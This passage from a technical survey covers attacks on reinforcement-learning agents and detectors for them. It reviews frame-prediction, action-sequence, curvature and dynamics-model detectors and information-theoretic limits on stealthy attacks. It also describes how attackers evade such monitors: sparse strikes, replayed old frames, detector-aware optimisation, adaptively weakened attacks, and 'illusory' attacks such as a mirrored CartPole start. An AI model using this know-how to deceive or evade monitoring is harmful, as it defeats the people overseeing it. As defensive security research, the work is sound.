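For the last column, the defender looks for a single extreme reading to catch the two large strikes, and adds up all 400 readings to catch the smaller ones. An extreme reading has to exceed about 4 standard deviations, because a clean episode of this length often contains one near 3. The two strikes are therefore much harder to find than a faint attack on every step, although they leave twice the evidence. They are slightly easier to find than the hundred scattered strikes.

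These calculations assume independent readings and an attack of known form. Consecutive screens in a game are far from independent, and a defender can't write down the distribution of an attack nobody has seen. Practical detectors therefore replace $\ell$ with a score computed from clean data.

### Comparing the screen with a prediction

The frame-prediction detector of Lin, Liu and colleagues compares the victim's action probabilities on the screen it receives with its probabilities on a predicted screen. To train the predictor, they collected a million frames per game from a victim that took random actions 30% of the time. They then attacked DQN victims in five Atari games with FGSM, iterative FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner method, changing each pixel by at most 0.003.

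The detector compared favourably with three others that examine one image at a time. Lin, Liu and colleagues counted only the perturbations that changed the victim's action, which is sensible because the rest do no direct harm. But they report precision and recall with half the steps under attack, and precision depends heavily on that share. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones. If half the frames are attacked, 99% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to 31% if two frames in 400 are attacked.

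Detection also depends on how accurately the model predicts. In Pong, detection improved as the model's prediction error fell during training. Lin, Liu and colleagues expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics, and consider unconstrained physical settings much harder.

They didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector, but they suggest two strategies such an attacker could use. The attacker could start several steps early to corrupt the frames used for the prediction, or design a perturbation that makes the predictor produce a misleading frame. They argue that starting early would make the attack easier to spot. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to defeat the defence without knowing about it. One of their precomputed patterns, made from averaged gradients, made a defended Pong victim lose every point at a budget of 0.01.

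### Checking the sequence of actions

Tekgul and colleagues' own detector, AD3, monitors only the victim's actions, not the screen. In normal play, some actions tend to follow others. AD3 records 12 clean episodes and estimates the probability of each action given the one before. It uses another 24 clean episodes to set a threshold. During play, it estimates the same probabilities for the current episode and computes their KL divergence from the recorded ones. If the divergence stays above the threshold over a window of steps, AD3 raises an alarm.

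Suppose a Pong victim normally follows "up" with another "up" 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time under attack. One unusual pair of actions is weak evidence of an attack, but the difference is clear over several hundred steps.

Tekgul and colleagues tested five attacks on victims trained with three algorithms, using ten episodes for each combination. In Pong, AD3 had perfect precision and recall for every combination. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations, but recall fell as low as 0.5 when the attack changed few actions. AD3 did worse in Breakout. When the victim used DQN, AD3 caught every attacked episode for four of the attacks, but with a precision of 0.7, which implies about four false alarms in ten clean episodes if they tested equal numbers of clean and attacked episodes. For the fifth attack, precision and recall were both 0.2.

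These results may be optimistic, because Tekgul and colleagues searched for the detector settings that scored best, which a defender who has never seen the attack can't do.

AD3 is also slow. In Pong it ignores the first 400 steps, while its statistics settle, and then uses a window of 200 steps, so an alarm can take about 40 seconds. In Breakout, Tekgul and colleagues shortened the two periods to 60 and 40 steps because an attacked game could end after only 112. Jianwen Sun and colleagues struck twice in a Pong test of about 67 steps, which would have ended before AD3 started checking. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade AD3 by striking less often, or by luring the victim to a chosen state with a limited number of perturbations. They tested neither, but they point out that striking less often also reduces the damage.

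### Measuring the curvature around an observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, need only the current observation and access to the victim's network. They start with a cost, $J(s) = -\ln \pi(a^* \mid s)$, where $a^*$ is the victim's preferred action in $s$. The cost is low when the victim is confident. The detector changes the observation by a small amount $\eta$, in a direction given by the signs of the cost's gradient, and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

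$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s)\cdot \eta\big]$$

This difference measures how much the cost curves. For example, a victim that gives its preferred action a probability of 0.90 has a cost of 0.105. The gradient might predict a rise to 0.205 when the true new cost is 0.145, so $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.060. If the true new cost is 0.200 instead, $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.005. A defender who has measured $\mathcal{L}$ in clean play, and found an average of −0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.010, would flag the second case because it is 5.5 standard deviations above the average.

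The measured curvature tends to be clearly negative at clean observations and higher at attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute this to how attackers find perturbations. An attacker searches for a nearby observation that makes the victim confident in a wrong action. If the cost curved sharply downwards at some point, a small further change would improve the attack, so the search wouldn't stop there. The paper proves a limit on how negative the curvature can be when the attacker reaches a local minimum of the cost plus a distance penalty. FGSM takes a single step and may not reach such a minimum, but the detector still detects it.

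In seven Atari games, the detector caught at least 99% of FGSM perturbations while flagging 1% of clean observations. It caught fewer perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for smaller changes. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attacker added $\lambda\mathcal{L}(s)$ to the quantity it minimises, so that it also searched for normal curvature, and used up to 30,000 search steps.

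| Game | Carlini-Wagner perturbations detected | Detected when the attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Road Runner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the victim's action less often, which is direct evidence of a trade-off between damage and detectability. The last column covers only attackers who gave up at most 10% of their effect on the victim's performance. An attacker who gave up more could presumably hide better, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't report how much better.

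They didn't test sparse attacks either. Their detector judges each observation separately, so it doesn't need a long attack, but a false-alarm rate of 1% means about four false alarms in every 400 clean steps. The defender could reduce these by feeding the flags into CUSUM. With the Seaquest figures for the informed attacker, a flag adds $\ln(0.381/0.01)$, or 3.6 nats, and a step without a flag subtracts about 0.5. If flags at different steps are independent, an attack at every step adds about 1.1 nats per step and reaches a threshold of 8 in seven or eight steps, or half a second. Two strikes can add at most 7.3 nats, even if the detector flags both, so they would not trigger the alarm by themselves.

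### Learning how the environment responds

Robots and vehicles follow physical laws, so a defender can also check whether each new state is a plausible result of the last action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEDM, a detector that uses five networks trained on clean play. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a range of possible next states, and the detector draws 200 samples from each range. Its score is the squared distance between the observed state and the closest of the 1,000 samples, so one close sample is enough to mark a step as normal.

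They tested it on four simulated control tasks, where they changed a robot's mass, altered its actions or pushed it with an outside force. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a disturbed step gets a higher score than a normal one. For severe disturbances, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96. For disturbances of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

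Haider and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the small disturbances reduced the victim's return by no more than 1%. This makes sense for faults, where damage tends to grow with size, but an attacker can choose small changes that do a lot of damage. On Walker2d, random noise reduced a victim's return by about a third, while an SA-RL attack with the same budget reduced it by three quarters.

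Haider and colleagues' results on faulty sensors are closer to an observation attack. PEDM detected random sensor noise almost perfectly, but was less reliable when readings drifted slowly away from the truth. In Lunar Lander, drift reduced the victim's return by 13%, and PEDM detected it with an AUC of 0.74. Because PEDM compares each reading with the previous one, which has also drifted, it measures only the small difference between them. Haider and colleagues didn't test any attackers, but Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their illusory attacks against this detector.

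### A stricter comparison in 2026

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained victims for each. Their detector, ACTI, also learns what normally follows each action. It trains one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one, and compares how well they fit. It then checks how unusual the result is for that point in an episode and averages over the last 20 steps.

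Many detectors' scores change over a normal episode. If an anomaly begins a third of the way through, a detector whose score always rises late in the episode will seem to have detected it. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each disturbed step with the same step of a matching clean episode. When they falsely labelled clean episodes as containing an anomaly, eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect one under the older method, which doesn't match steps this way.

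The table shows results for four detectors. DEXTER, from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), checks statistics of recent readings for unusual patterns.

| Detector | AUC | Clean steps flagged when it catches 95% of disturbed ones | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 steps |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 steps |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 steps |
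| CUSUM on raw states | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 steps |

CUSUM's poor result doesn't contradict the theory, because the detector accumulated the raw state's deviations from its average, not log-likelihood ratios. A robot's position can be far from its average even in a normal run.

Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model, which did about as well as the version with both models and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Averaging the scores over several steps helped more than the backward model did. In a test with medium-severity disturbances that lasted to the end of the episode, lengthening the window from one step to 20 raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The same averaging would probably make a one-step attack harder to detect, because only a twentieth of that step's score would count toward the average.

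The detection delays also look better than they are. For most detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, the alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean steps. If false alarms were independent, a detector would raise one after 20 steps on average, even with no anomaly. Averaging makes them come in clusters, so the typical wait is longer, but some of the quick detections may still be chance false alarms.

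All the disturbances were faults, such as noisy sensors and stuck motors. ACTI had difficulty detecting delayed observations, with an AUC of only about 0.68 in Lunar Lander and in a simplified Breakout. A screen from a few steps ago is still a normal screen, which suggests that an attacker might get past such detectors by showing the agent old screens.

The detector in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines a learned model of state changes with conformal prediction, a statistical method that can limit the rate of false alarms. That limit comes from clean data, so the defender can't use it to estimate how many attacks will get through. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a measure of uncertainty to check each step for planted triggers. Its tests include TrojDRL's patches in three Atari games and triggers activated by an opponent's actions in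 four two-player games.

### After the alarm

A victim may be able to keep acting by replacing a suspect observation with a predicted frame. When Lin, Liu and colleagues tested this, the victim kept most of its return even when they attacked a large share of steps. Taking random actions after each alarm worked much worse. But in Tekgul and colleagues' Freeway test, substitution lowered the return from 34 to 32 when there was no attack, and it saved only 4.4 points against their averaged-gradient pattern at a budget of 0.02.

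One proposal is for the victim to suspend the episode after an alarm if losing would be worse than stopping. In a Pong test of the AD3 detector with a perturbation budget of 0.02, victims trained to resist small perturbations lost between 90% and 100% of games, while victims with AD3 lost none. AD3 raised an alarm in every game, and interrupted games didn't count as losses, but the victims didn't win them either. If the attacker wants to stop a delivery robot from delivering, suspending the episode achieves that aim, and the attacker could even trigger the detector on purpose.

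Haider and colleagues propose handing control to a fallback, such as a human operator. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can teach operators to ignore warnings. Suppose an attacker targets one episode in a thousand, and a detector catches 95% of attacked episodes but also flags 1% of clean ones. The detector will raise about 11 alarms per thousand episodes, about 10 of them false.

The victim also has to detect an attack early enough to respond. Frame prediction and the curvature test can check the observation before the victim acts, so they may prevent the first wrong action. AD3 has to wait for the victim's actions, and ACTI's average takes several steps to rise. Two consecutive strikes in Pong take about 0.13 seconds, while 11 steps take more than 0.7 seconds, so the victim may already have lost the point when a slower detector raises the alarm.

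## The least detectable attack for a given loss: results from statistics and control

A detector can miss an attack because the attack is well hidden or because the detector is poor. To measure how well an attack is hidden, we need to know how quickly the best possible detector would notice it. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, studied this for action attacks. Their attacker sees the state $s$, intercepts the victim's chosen action $a$, and sends the environment a different action $\bar a$. The victim sees the true states that follow but not $\bar a$. It also calculates its reward from its own action, so its only evidence of an attack is that the next states are unusual for the actions it chose.

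### A small change can be easy to detect

Most earlier attacks limit the distance between the original signal and the altered one. Russo and Proutiere point out that this doesn't guarantee stealth, because detection depends on what the victim checks and because a limit on distance ignores how the environment reacts.

Suppose a machine's next position is its current position plus the action plus Gaussian noise, and an attacker adds 0.1 to every action. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each step gives the defender 0.005 nats of evidence. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same change moves the machine by ten standard deviations and gives 50 nats, so one step is enough to expose the attack.

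The environment's dynamics also limit the damage. For rewards between 0 and $R^*$, Russo and Proutiere prove that the victim's expected discounted return falls by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R^*}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a,\bar a} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)\big)$$

where $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Huan Zhang and colleagues' bound for observation attacks depends on how much the victim's policy changes, but this one doesn't involve the policy at all. Russo and Proutiere take this as a hint that a robust policy may not always exist, in which case detecting attacks would be a better defence.

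The policy's absence from the bound is weak evidence that the policy doesn't matter, because taking the worst case over all states and actions removes it from the formula either way. The bound is also very loose, like the one from Huan Zhang and colleagues.

### The information rate

Let $\phi$ be the attacker's rule for choosing replacement actions, which may be random. Under attack, the next state follows $P^\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)$, the average of $P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)$ over the replacements that the attacker might choose. The information rate is the average KL divergence per step between attacked and normal transitions:

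$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The average covers the states that the victim visits under attack and the actions it chooses there. If the defender allows one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, the shortest possible average delay before detection is about

$$\frac{\ln \bar T}{I}$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, CUSUM achieves the shortest possible detection delay for a change that starts at the worst possible moment. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews this result, and Russo and Proutiere use a later version that covers Markov decision processes.

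With 10,000 steps between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of about 16 steps for an attack with $I = 0.56$ and about 44 steps for one with $I = 0.21$. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 4 steps to the first delay and 11 to the second. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the KL divergence determines this trade-off between delay and false alarms.

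### Giving each replacement a price

The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible while keeping $I$ below a cap. This problem is hard to solve directly because $I$ depends on the whole mixture of replacements in each state. Russo and Proutiere therefore replace $I$ with an upper bound, $\bar I$, which assigns each replacement a fixed number, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a))$, and averages these numbers.

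With fixed prices, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Let $\xi(s,a,\bar a)$ be the share of steps on which the victim is in state $s$, chooses $a$ and has it replaced by $\bar a$. To find the least detectable attack that reduces the victim's average reward to $\rho$ or less, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\xi}\;\sum_{s,a,\bar a}\xi(s,a,\bar a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s,a,\bar a}\xi(s,a,\bar a)\,r(s,a) \le \rho$$

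Further constraints keep $\xi$ consistent with the victim's policy and the environment's dynamics. Repeating the calculation for decreasing values of $\rho$ shows the least evidence an attack must leave to cause each level of damage. An operator could use these results to compare policies before deploying one.

The linear program can overestimate how detectable an attack is. Suppose the victim's action leads to states A and B equally often, while one replacement action leads to A 80% of the time and another leads to B 80% of the time. An attacker who picks between the two replacements with equal probability still produces A and B equally often, so there is nothing to detect. The true information rate is zero, but the linear program calculates 0.19 nats per step. The attack it finds is at least as hard to detect as calculated, but an even stealthier one may exist.

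### Why the best attack is random

A random attack can produce exactly the allowed amount of evidence, while a fixed rule may produce either too much evidence or no damage. Randomness also weakens the evidence. Suppose a warehouse normally runs short on half of all days, and a tampered order raises the chance to 98%. Tampering every day gives the defender about 0.60 nats of evidence per day. Tampering on a random third of days makes the warehouse run short on 66% of days and gives the defender only 0.05 nats per day. The extra shortages fall to a third, but the evidence falls to less than a tenth, so the attacker does more total damage before an alarm. As with scattered strikes on a victim's observations, the attacker benefits because the defender can't tell which days to check.

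### A warehouse and a linear system

Russo and Proutiere's first experiment is also about a warehouse, which holds up to 35 items. Each day, the victim orders stock for the next day without knowing the demand, which averages six items. It pays for orders and storage and earns money from sales.

In this task, raising the victim's order is far riskier for the attacker than lowering it. If the warehouse holds 10 items and the victim orders 5, tomorrow's stock can't exceed 15, so a count of 16 would prove that someone had changed the order. But high demand could explain an unexpectedly low count. Russo and Proutiere excluded replacements that could lead to results impossible without an attack, because they would make $I$ infinite.

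They then compared three attacks that did similar damage. The first could change each order by at most three items. The second was the optimal random attack from the linear program, with detectability capped at 0.21. The third followed a fixed rule, with a penalty for detectability instead of a cap. The optimal attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the size-limited one. The fixed rule gave the attacker little control over detectability, since its information rate was either about 0.56 or, with a heavier penalty, zero.

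This is one small task, and the CUSUM detector was given the exact transitions under each attack. Russo and Proutiere also tested a detector that estimated the attacked transitions from recent data, which is closer to a real defender's position.

The second experiment uses a linear system with two continuous state variables, which the victim tries to keep near zero. The attacker adds its own signal to the control and minimises the average information per step minus $\beta$ times the average squared distance from zero. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on damage. Damage and detectability both rise with $\beta$ until the attacked system reaches the edge of instability at $\beta^* \approx 0.373$. Above that value, the attacker does best by letting the state grow without limit, which would be obvious to anyone watching.

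Random noise helps the attacker here too. Russo and Proutiere prove that the best Gaussian attack beats the best attack without randomness for every $\beta$ below $\beta^*$. A one-dimensional system with no memory and a natural noise variance of 1 shows why. To raise the average squared distance by 0.1, the attacker can add random noise with a variance of 0.1, which gives the defender 0.0023 nats per step. A constant push with the same effect gives 0.05 nats, about 20 times as much.

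### Attacks that leave no evidence

In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025) study when an action attack can stay hidden forever. Their victim sees every state but learns its average reward only at the end. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and every policy keeps returning to the same set of states. They prove that an attack stays hidden if it leaves the probabilities of moving between states unchanged, and that if it changes any of them, a victim that watches for long enough will detect it with certainty.

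Suppose one action earns a reward of 5 and another earns 4, and both lead to state A with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2. The attacker can replace the better action with the worse one forever, and the victim loses 1 per step. This attack would do no damage in Russo and Proutiere's model, because they count the reward for the action the victim chose. To do damage in their model, the attacker has to change which states the victim reaches, and this always leaves some evidence. Santi and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for losses such as wasted fuel, which occur whether or not the victim measures them.

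The attacker can also mix several replacements, as long as the mixture reproduces the normal probabilities. This is impossible in a given state if the actions' lists of next-state probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, a linear program finds the most damaging hidden mixture, if one exists.

The theorem assumes that the victim checks only the sequence of states, but a victim that chooses actions at random can also record which ones it sent. Suppose it flips a coin between an action that usually leads to state A and one that usually leads to state B, and the attacker replaces both with an action that leads to A and B equally often. The sequence of states looks normal, but the victim can tell from its record that its choices no longer affect which state comes next.

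For attacks that do change the transitions, Santi and colleagues show that the best test's chance of missing the attack falls exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on the KL divergence between normal and attacked transitions. If the victim doesn't know what the attack looks like, it should compare the observed transition frequencies with the normal ones and raise an alarm if the divergence is large. AD3 does something similar with the victim's actions.

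Santi and colleagues also suggest that an operator could defend against such attacks by accepting a policy with a slightly lower return if an attacker could do less harm by replacing it unnoticed. This is another reason to suspect that the victim's policy matters.

### Attacks that adapt to the false-alarm rate

The delay formula assumes the attack stays the same however strict the detector is. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers an attacker who knows the average time between false alarms, $\bar T$, and weakens the attack as $\bar T$ grows. It proves that such an attacker can make the delay grow in proportion to $\bar T$ rather than to its logarithm.

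Suppose $\bar T$ is 10,000 and $I$ is 0.0001. The logarithmic formula gives a delay of 92,000 steps, which can't be right because a false alarm would usually come much sooner. The classical approximations for CUSUM, which Ramtin and colleagues prove exact in the limit they study, give about 4,600 steps. The detector therefore raises an alarm only about twice as fast as it would if there were no attack.

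The total damage depends on how much harm such a faint attack does at each step. Suppose the natural noise has a standard deviation of 1, the attacker adds a constant shift, and the damage at each step equals the shift. A shift of 1 lasts about 18 steps before detection and does about 18 units of damage in total. A shift of 0.014 lasts about 4,600 steps and does about 65. But in Pong, an attacker does harm only by changing the victim's action, so a perturbation too small to change it does no damage, however long it lasts.

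Ramtin and colleagues assume independent observations and work out the results for Gaussian and exponential distributions. The states of a game or a robot are not independent, so their results don't apply directly to a trained agent.

An attack may also end long before these long-run averages become meaningful. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), a paper on nonlinear control systems, measures stealth by the KL divergence but warns that this may be unsuitable over a limited time. A small divergence still guarantees stealth. If the divergence $D$ over a whole episode is 0.02 nats, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, or 10 percentage points. But an attack with a large divergence can also go undetected. An attacker who causes an otherwise impossible transition in one episode out of a hundred produces an infinite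 divergence but leaves no trace in the other 99.

### Detecting a fake environment without a model

The detectors in these results compare transitions with their normal probabilities. A DQN victim doesn't have these probabilities, only estimates of $Q$. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that such estimates can be enough to detect an attacker who replaces the victim's entire view of the environment.

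The attacker first observes the system for $t_b$ steps and builds a model of the environment by counting how often each state follows each action. It then cuts the victim off from the real system and sends the victim states generated by the model, while steering the real system towards harmful states.

After each step, the victim calculates how far the result differs from its own estimates:

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

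It averages $d$ separately for each combination of state and action. If the victim's estimates are all within $\epsilon$ of the true optimal values, these averages normally settle within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero. The attacker's modelling errors push them further away. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the smallest error in expected value that the fake model causes for any combination of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their test is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 over time, if and only if

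$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fake model has to be wrong by more than 0.38 everywhere. If the attacker is active only half the time, this threshold doubles to 0.76. Attacking less often therefore helps the attacker proportionally.

The result is a race between two learners. The attacker's modelling error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_b}$, and the victim's error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_a}$, where $t_a$ is its training time. To stay ahead, the victim needs a training time of

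$$t_a = \Theta\!\left(\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,t_b\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant". Rani and Franceschetti also prove that no detector can do better than a linear relationship between $t_a$ and $t_b$. In their simulation, an agent walked randomly along a line of 11 positions. They ran 1,000 trials for each pair of training times, and the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as predicted.

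The factor in front of $t_b$ is about 9 in the simulation, which used $\gamma = 0.4$, but about 4 million with $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice for deep reinforcement learning. At the higher value, if the unspecified constant is close to 1, an attacker who listens for an hour forces the victim to train for about 450 years.

The test also checks only average values. If the real next state is always worth 5 and the fake one is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average deviation doesn't change, although a detector that checked the states themselves would detect the attack immediately. The guarantee fails too if the attacker has learned even one action's outcome perfectly, because $\Phi_{\min}$ is then zero. The victim might still detect the attack through other actions, since the test raises an alarm based on the largest average deviation.

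Besides monitoring the system, a defender can design its control signals to make attacks easier to detect. *Learning based attacks in Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) studies this defense against a similar attacker in linear systems.

### Hiding the true dynamics during training

Some attacks can work even if the victim knows all about them. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025), the attacker interferes with training so that the victim can't tell which environment it will face afterwards.

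In their example, a military force sends drones to test whether an opponent has strong air defences. Before the drones arrive, the opponent flips a coin to decide whether to show strong defences, borrowing them if necessary. Even if the attacking force knows about the coin, it learns nothing about the opponent's real defences from what it sees.

In the general version, the true dynamics $X$ come from a finite list with known probabilities, and the attacker shows the victim dynamics $Y$. The attacker chooses the probabilities of each $Y$ to minimise the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $X$, while keeping the average cost within a limit. This resembles rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe data to a given accuracy.

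Lu and colleagues assume that each $X$ has a different best policy and that using any other policy costs the victim more than some amount $\epsilon$. They then prove a lower bound on the victim's expected loss $R$:

$$R \ge \epsilon P_e, \qquad P_e \ge \frac{H(X) - I(X;Y) - 1}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $P_e$ is the probability that the victim's best guess about $X$ is wrong, $n$ is the number of possible environments, and $H(X)$ is the victim's initial uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely environments, $H(X)$ is 3. If the attacker reveals nothing, the formula gives a lower bound of two-thirds on $P_e$, and the actual value is seven-eighths. If one bit leaks, the lower bound falls to one-third.

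In a test with three states and two possible environments, an attack that revealed nothing reduced the victim's value by 44.3% compared with no attack. Lu and colleagues also attacked a DQN agent learning CartPole. They chose at random whether to add a constant offset to all its observations during training.

They present randomness as the reason the victim can't undo the attack, but randomness isn't necessary as long as different environments look the same during training. In one of their examples, disguising the first environment as the second has a cost of 1.5, and the reverse has a cost of 2. Flipping a coin to decide which environment to show has an average cost of 0.875. Always showing the second hides the true environment just as well, at an average cost of only 0.75.

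The word "invincible" in the title applies only to a victim that has finished learning. A victim that keeps learning after deployment sees the true dynamics and can correct its policy, unless the attacker continues to interfere. A victim that no longer learns could still compare its first real transitions with those from training and stop if they don't match.

### Where the assumptions fail for large neural agents

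Russo and Proutiere's linear program needs a variable for every combination of state, action and replacement, which is manageable for a warehouse with 36 possible stock levels but not for Atari screens. For larger problems, Russo and Proutiere suggest training the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty based on the log-likelihood ratio of each transition. To compute this ratio for a victim that sees images, the attacker would need a model that gives accurate probabilities for whole screens. They leave observation attacks to future work, and Franzmeyer and colleagues later applied a similar constraint to what the victim sees.

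Rani and Franceschetti's test requires the victim to visit the same state-action pairs many times, while an agent that learns from images may rarely see exactly the same screen twice. The test also requires a limit on the error of every $Q$ estimate, which neural networks don't normally provide, and Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks to future work. Lu and colleagues assume a finite list of possible environments with known probabilities, which might exist for a few versions of a simulator but probably not for a robot in a city.

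The results about information rates also depend on randomness in the environment. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so a replaced action either doesn't change the next state or leads to one that would be impossible without an attack, which makes the KL divergence zero or infinite. A defender with a perfect simulator and exact measurements would detect any effective action attack after one step. A real defender has a learned model with errors, and the attacker can keep the attack's effects within those errors. The detection delay then depends on the quality of the defender's model as well as on the attack.

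## Attacks constrained to look statistically normal: illusory attacks

Russo and Proutiere limited the evidence an action attack leaves, but their victim still sees the true states. An observation attacker has more freedom because it controls everything the victim sees. Franzmeyer and colleagues asked how much damage such an attacker can do if the victim's observations must stay statistically close to those of an ordinary episode.

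The idea first appeared in a 2022 workshop paper, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*. It argues that a victim can easily detect attacks that use small perturbations, because the altered observations don't fit the victim's actions. SA-RL, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, alters each true state separately, so successive false observations may contradict each other. In CartPole, the cart seems to jump sideways in a way no push could cause. An illusory attacker avoids this by making each false observation a plausible result of the previous false one and the victim's last action.

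### The constraint

A history is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of histories without an attack and $P_\nu$ the distribution under attacker $\nu$. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\nu \,\|\, P_0) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how much evidence of an attack a whole history can contain, not the size of a change. If $\epsilon = 0$, attacked and clean histories have the same distribution, so any detector that uses only observations and actions flags attacked episodes exactly as often as clean ones, however many episodes it examines. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

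With a larger $\epsilon$, detection becomes possible but not certain. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for a similar problem, in which an agent hides its behaviour from a supervisor. By the standard form of this inequality, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence. With $D = 2$, the sum is at least 6.8%, so a detector with 3% false alarms must miss at least 3.8% of attacks.

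### A one-step example

Suppose an episode lasts one step. The victim is in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state has a different correct action. The attacker can report either state.

| Attack | Victim sees A | Victim sees B | Victim deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | Never |
| Always lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | Always |
| Always misreport A, misreport B half the time | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 of the time |

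Always lying reverses the frequencies, which gives a divergence of $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.23 nats. A CUSUM detector that allows one false alarm per 1,000 episodes would need about 30 episodes to detect this attack. The attack in the last row keeps the normal frequencies, so it is undetectable, although it deceives the victim in two episodes out of three.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a return of 1/6 for the perfect attack. This is correct if the rewards are unequal, for example 2 in A and 1/2 in B. If the correct action earned 1 in both states and a mistake earned nothing, the return would be 1/3, because the victim is right only when the state is B and the attacker reports B. For the attack that always lies, they report a divergence of about 0.11, but the frequencies give 0.23 nats (0.33 bits).

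Allowing the attacker to leave a little evidence helps it a lot. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can misreport B about 73% of the time and deceive the victim in 82% of episodes. This is nearly half of the extra deceptions that constant lying would produce, with about a fifth of the divergence.

### A mirrored start

The perfect attack on longer tasks uses the same principle. A CartPole episode begins with the cart and pole almost at rest, and a lean to the left is as likely as an equal lean to the right. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true start, so a pole leaning slightly to the right seems to lean slightly to the left. It then stops reporting the real system and runs a simulation from the false start, using the victim's actions:

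$$o_0 = 2c - s_0, \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the centre of symmetry and $p$ gives the environment's normal transitions. The victim moves the cart left to catch a pole that seems to be falling left, which makes the real pole fall faster to the right. Meanwhile, the victim sees a balanced pole.

This attack requires no training and no access to the victim's network. An attacker could instead draw the false start at random from the normal starting positions. That would be equally undetectable and wouldn't require symmetry, but the false start would sometimes be close to the true one.

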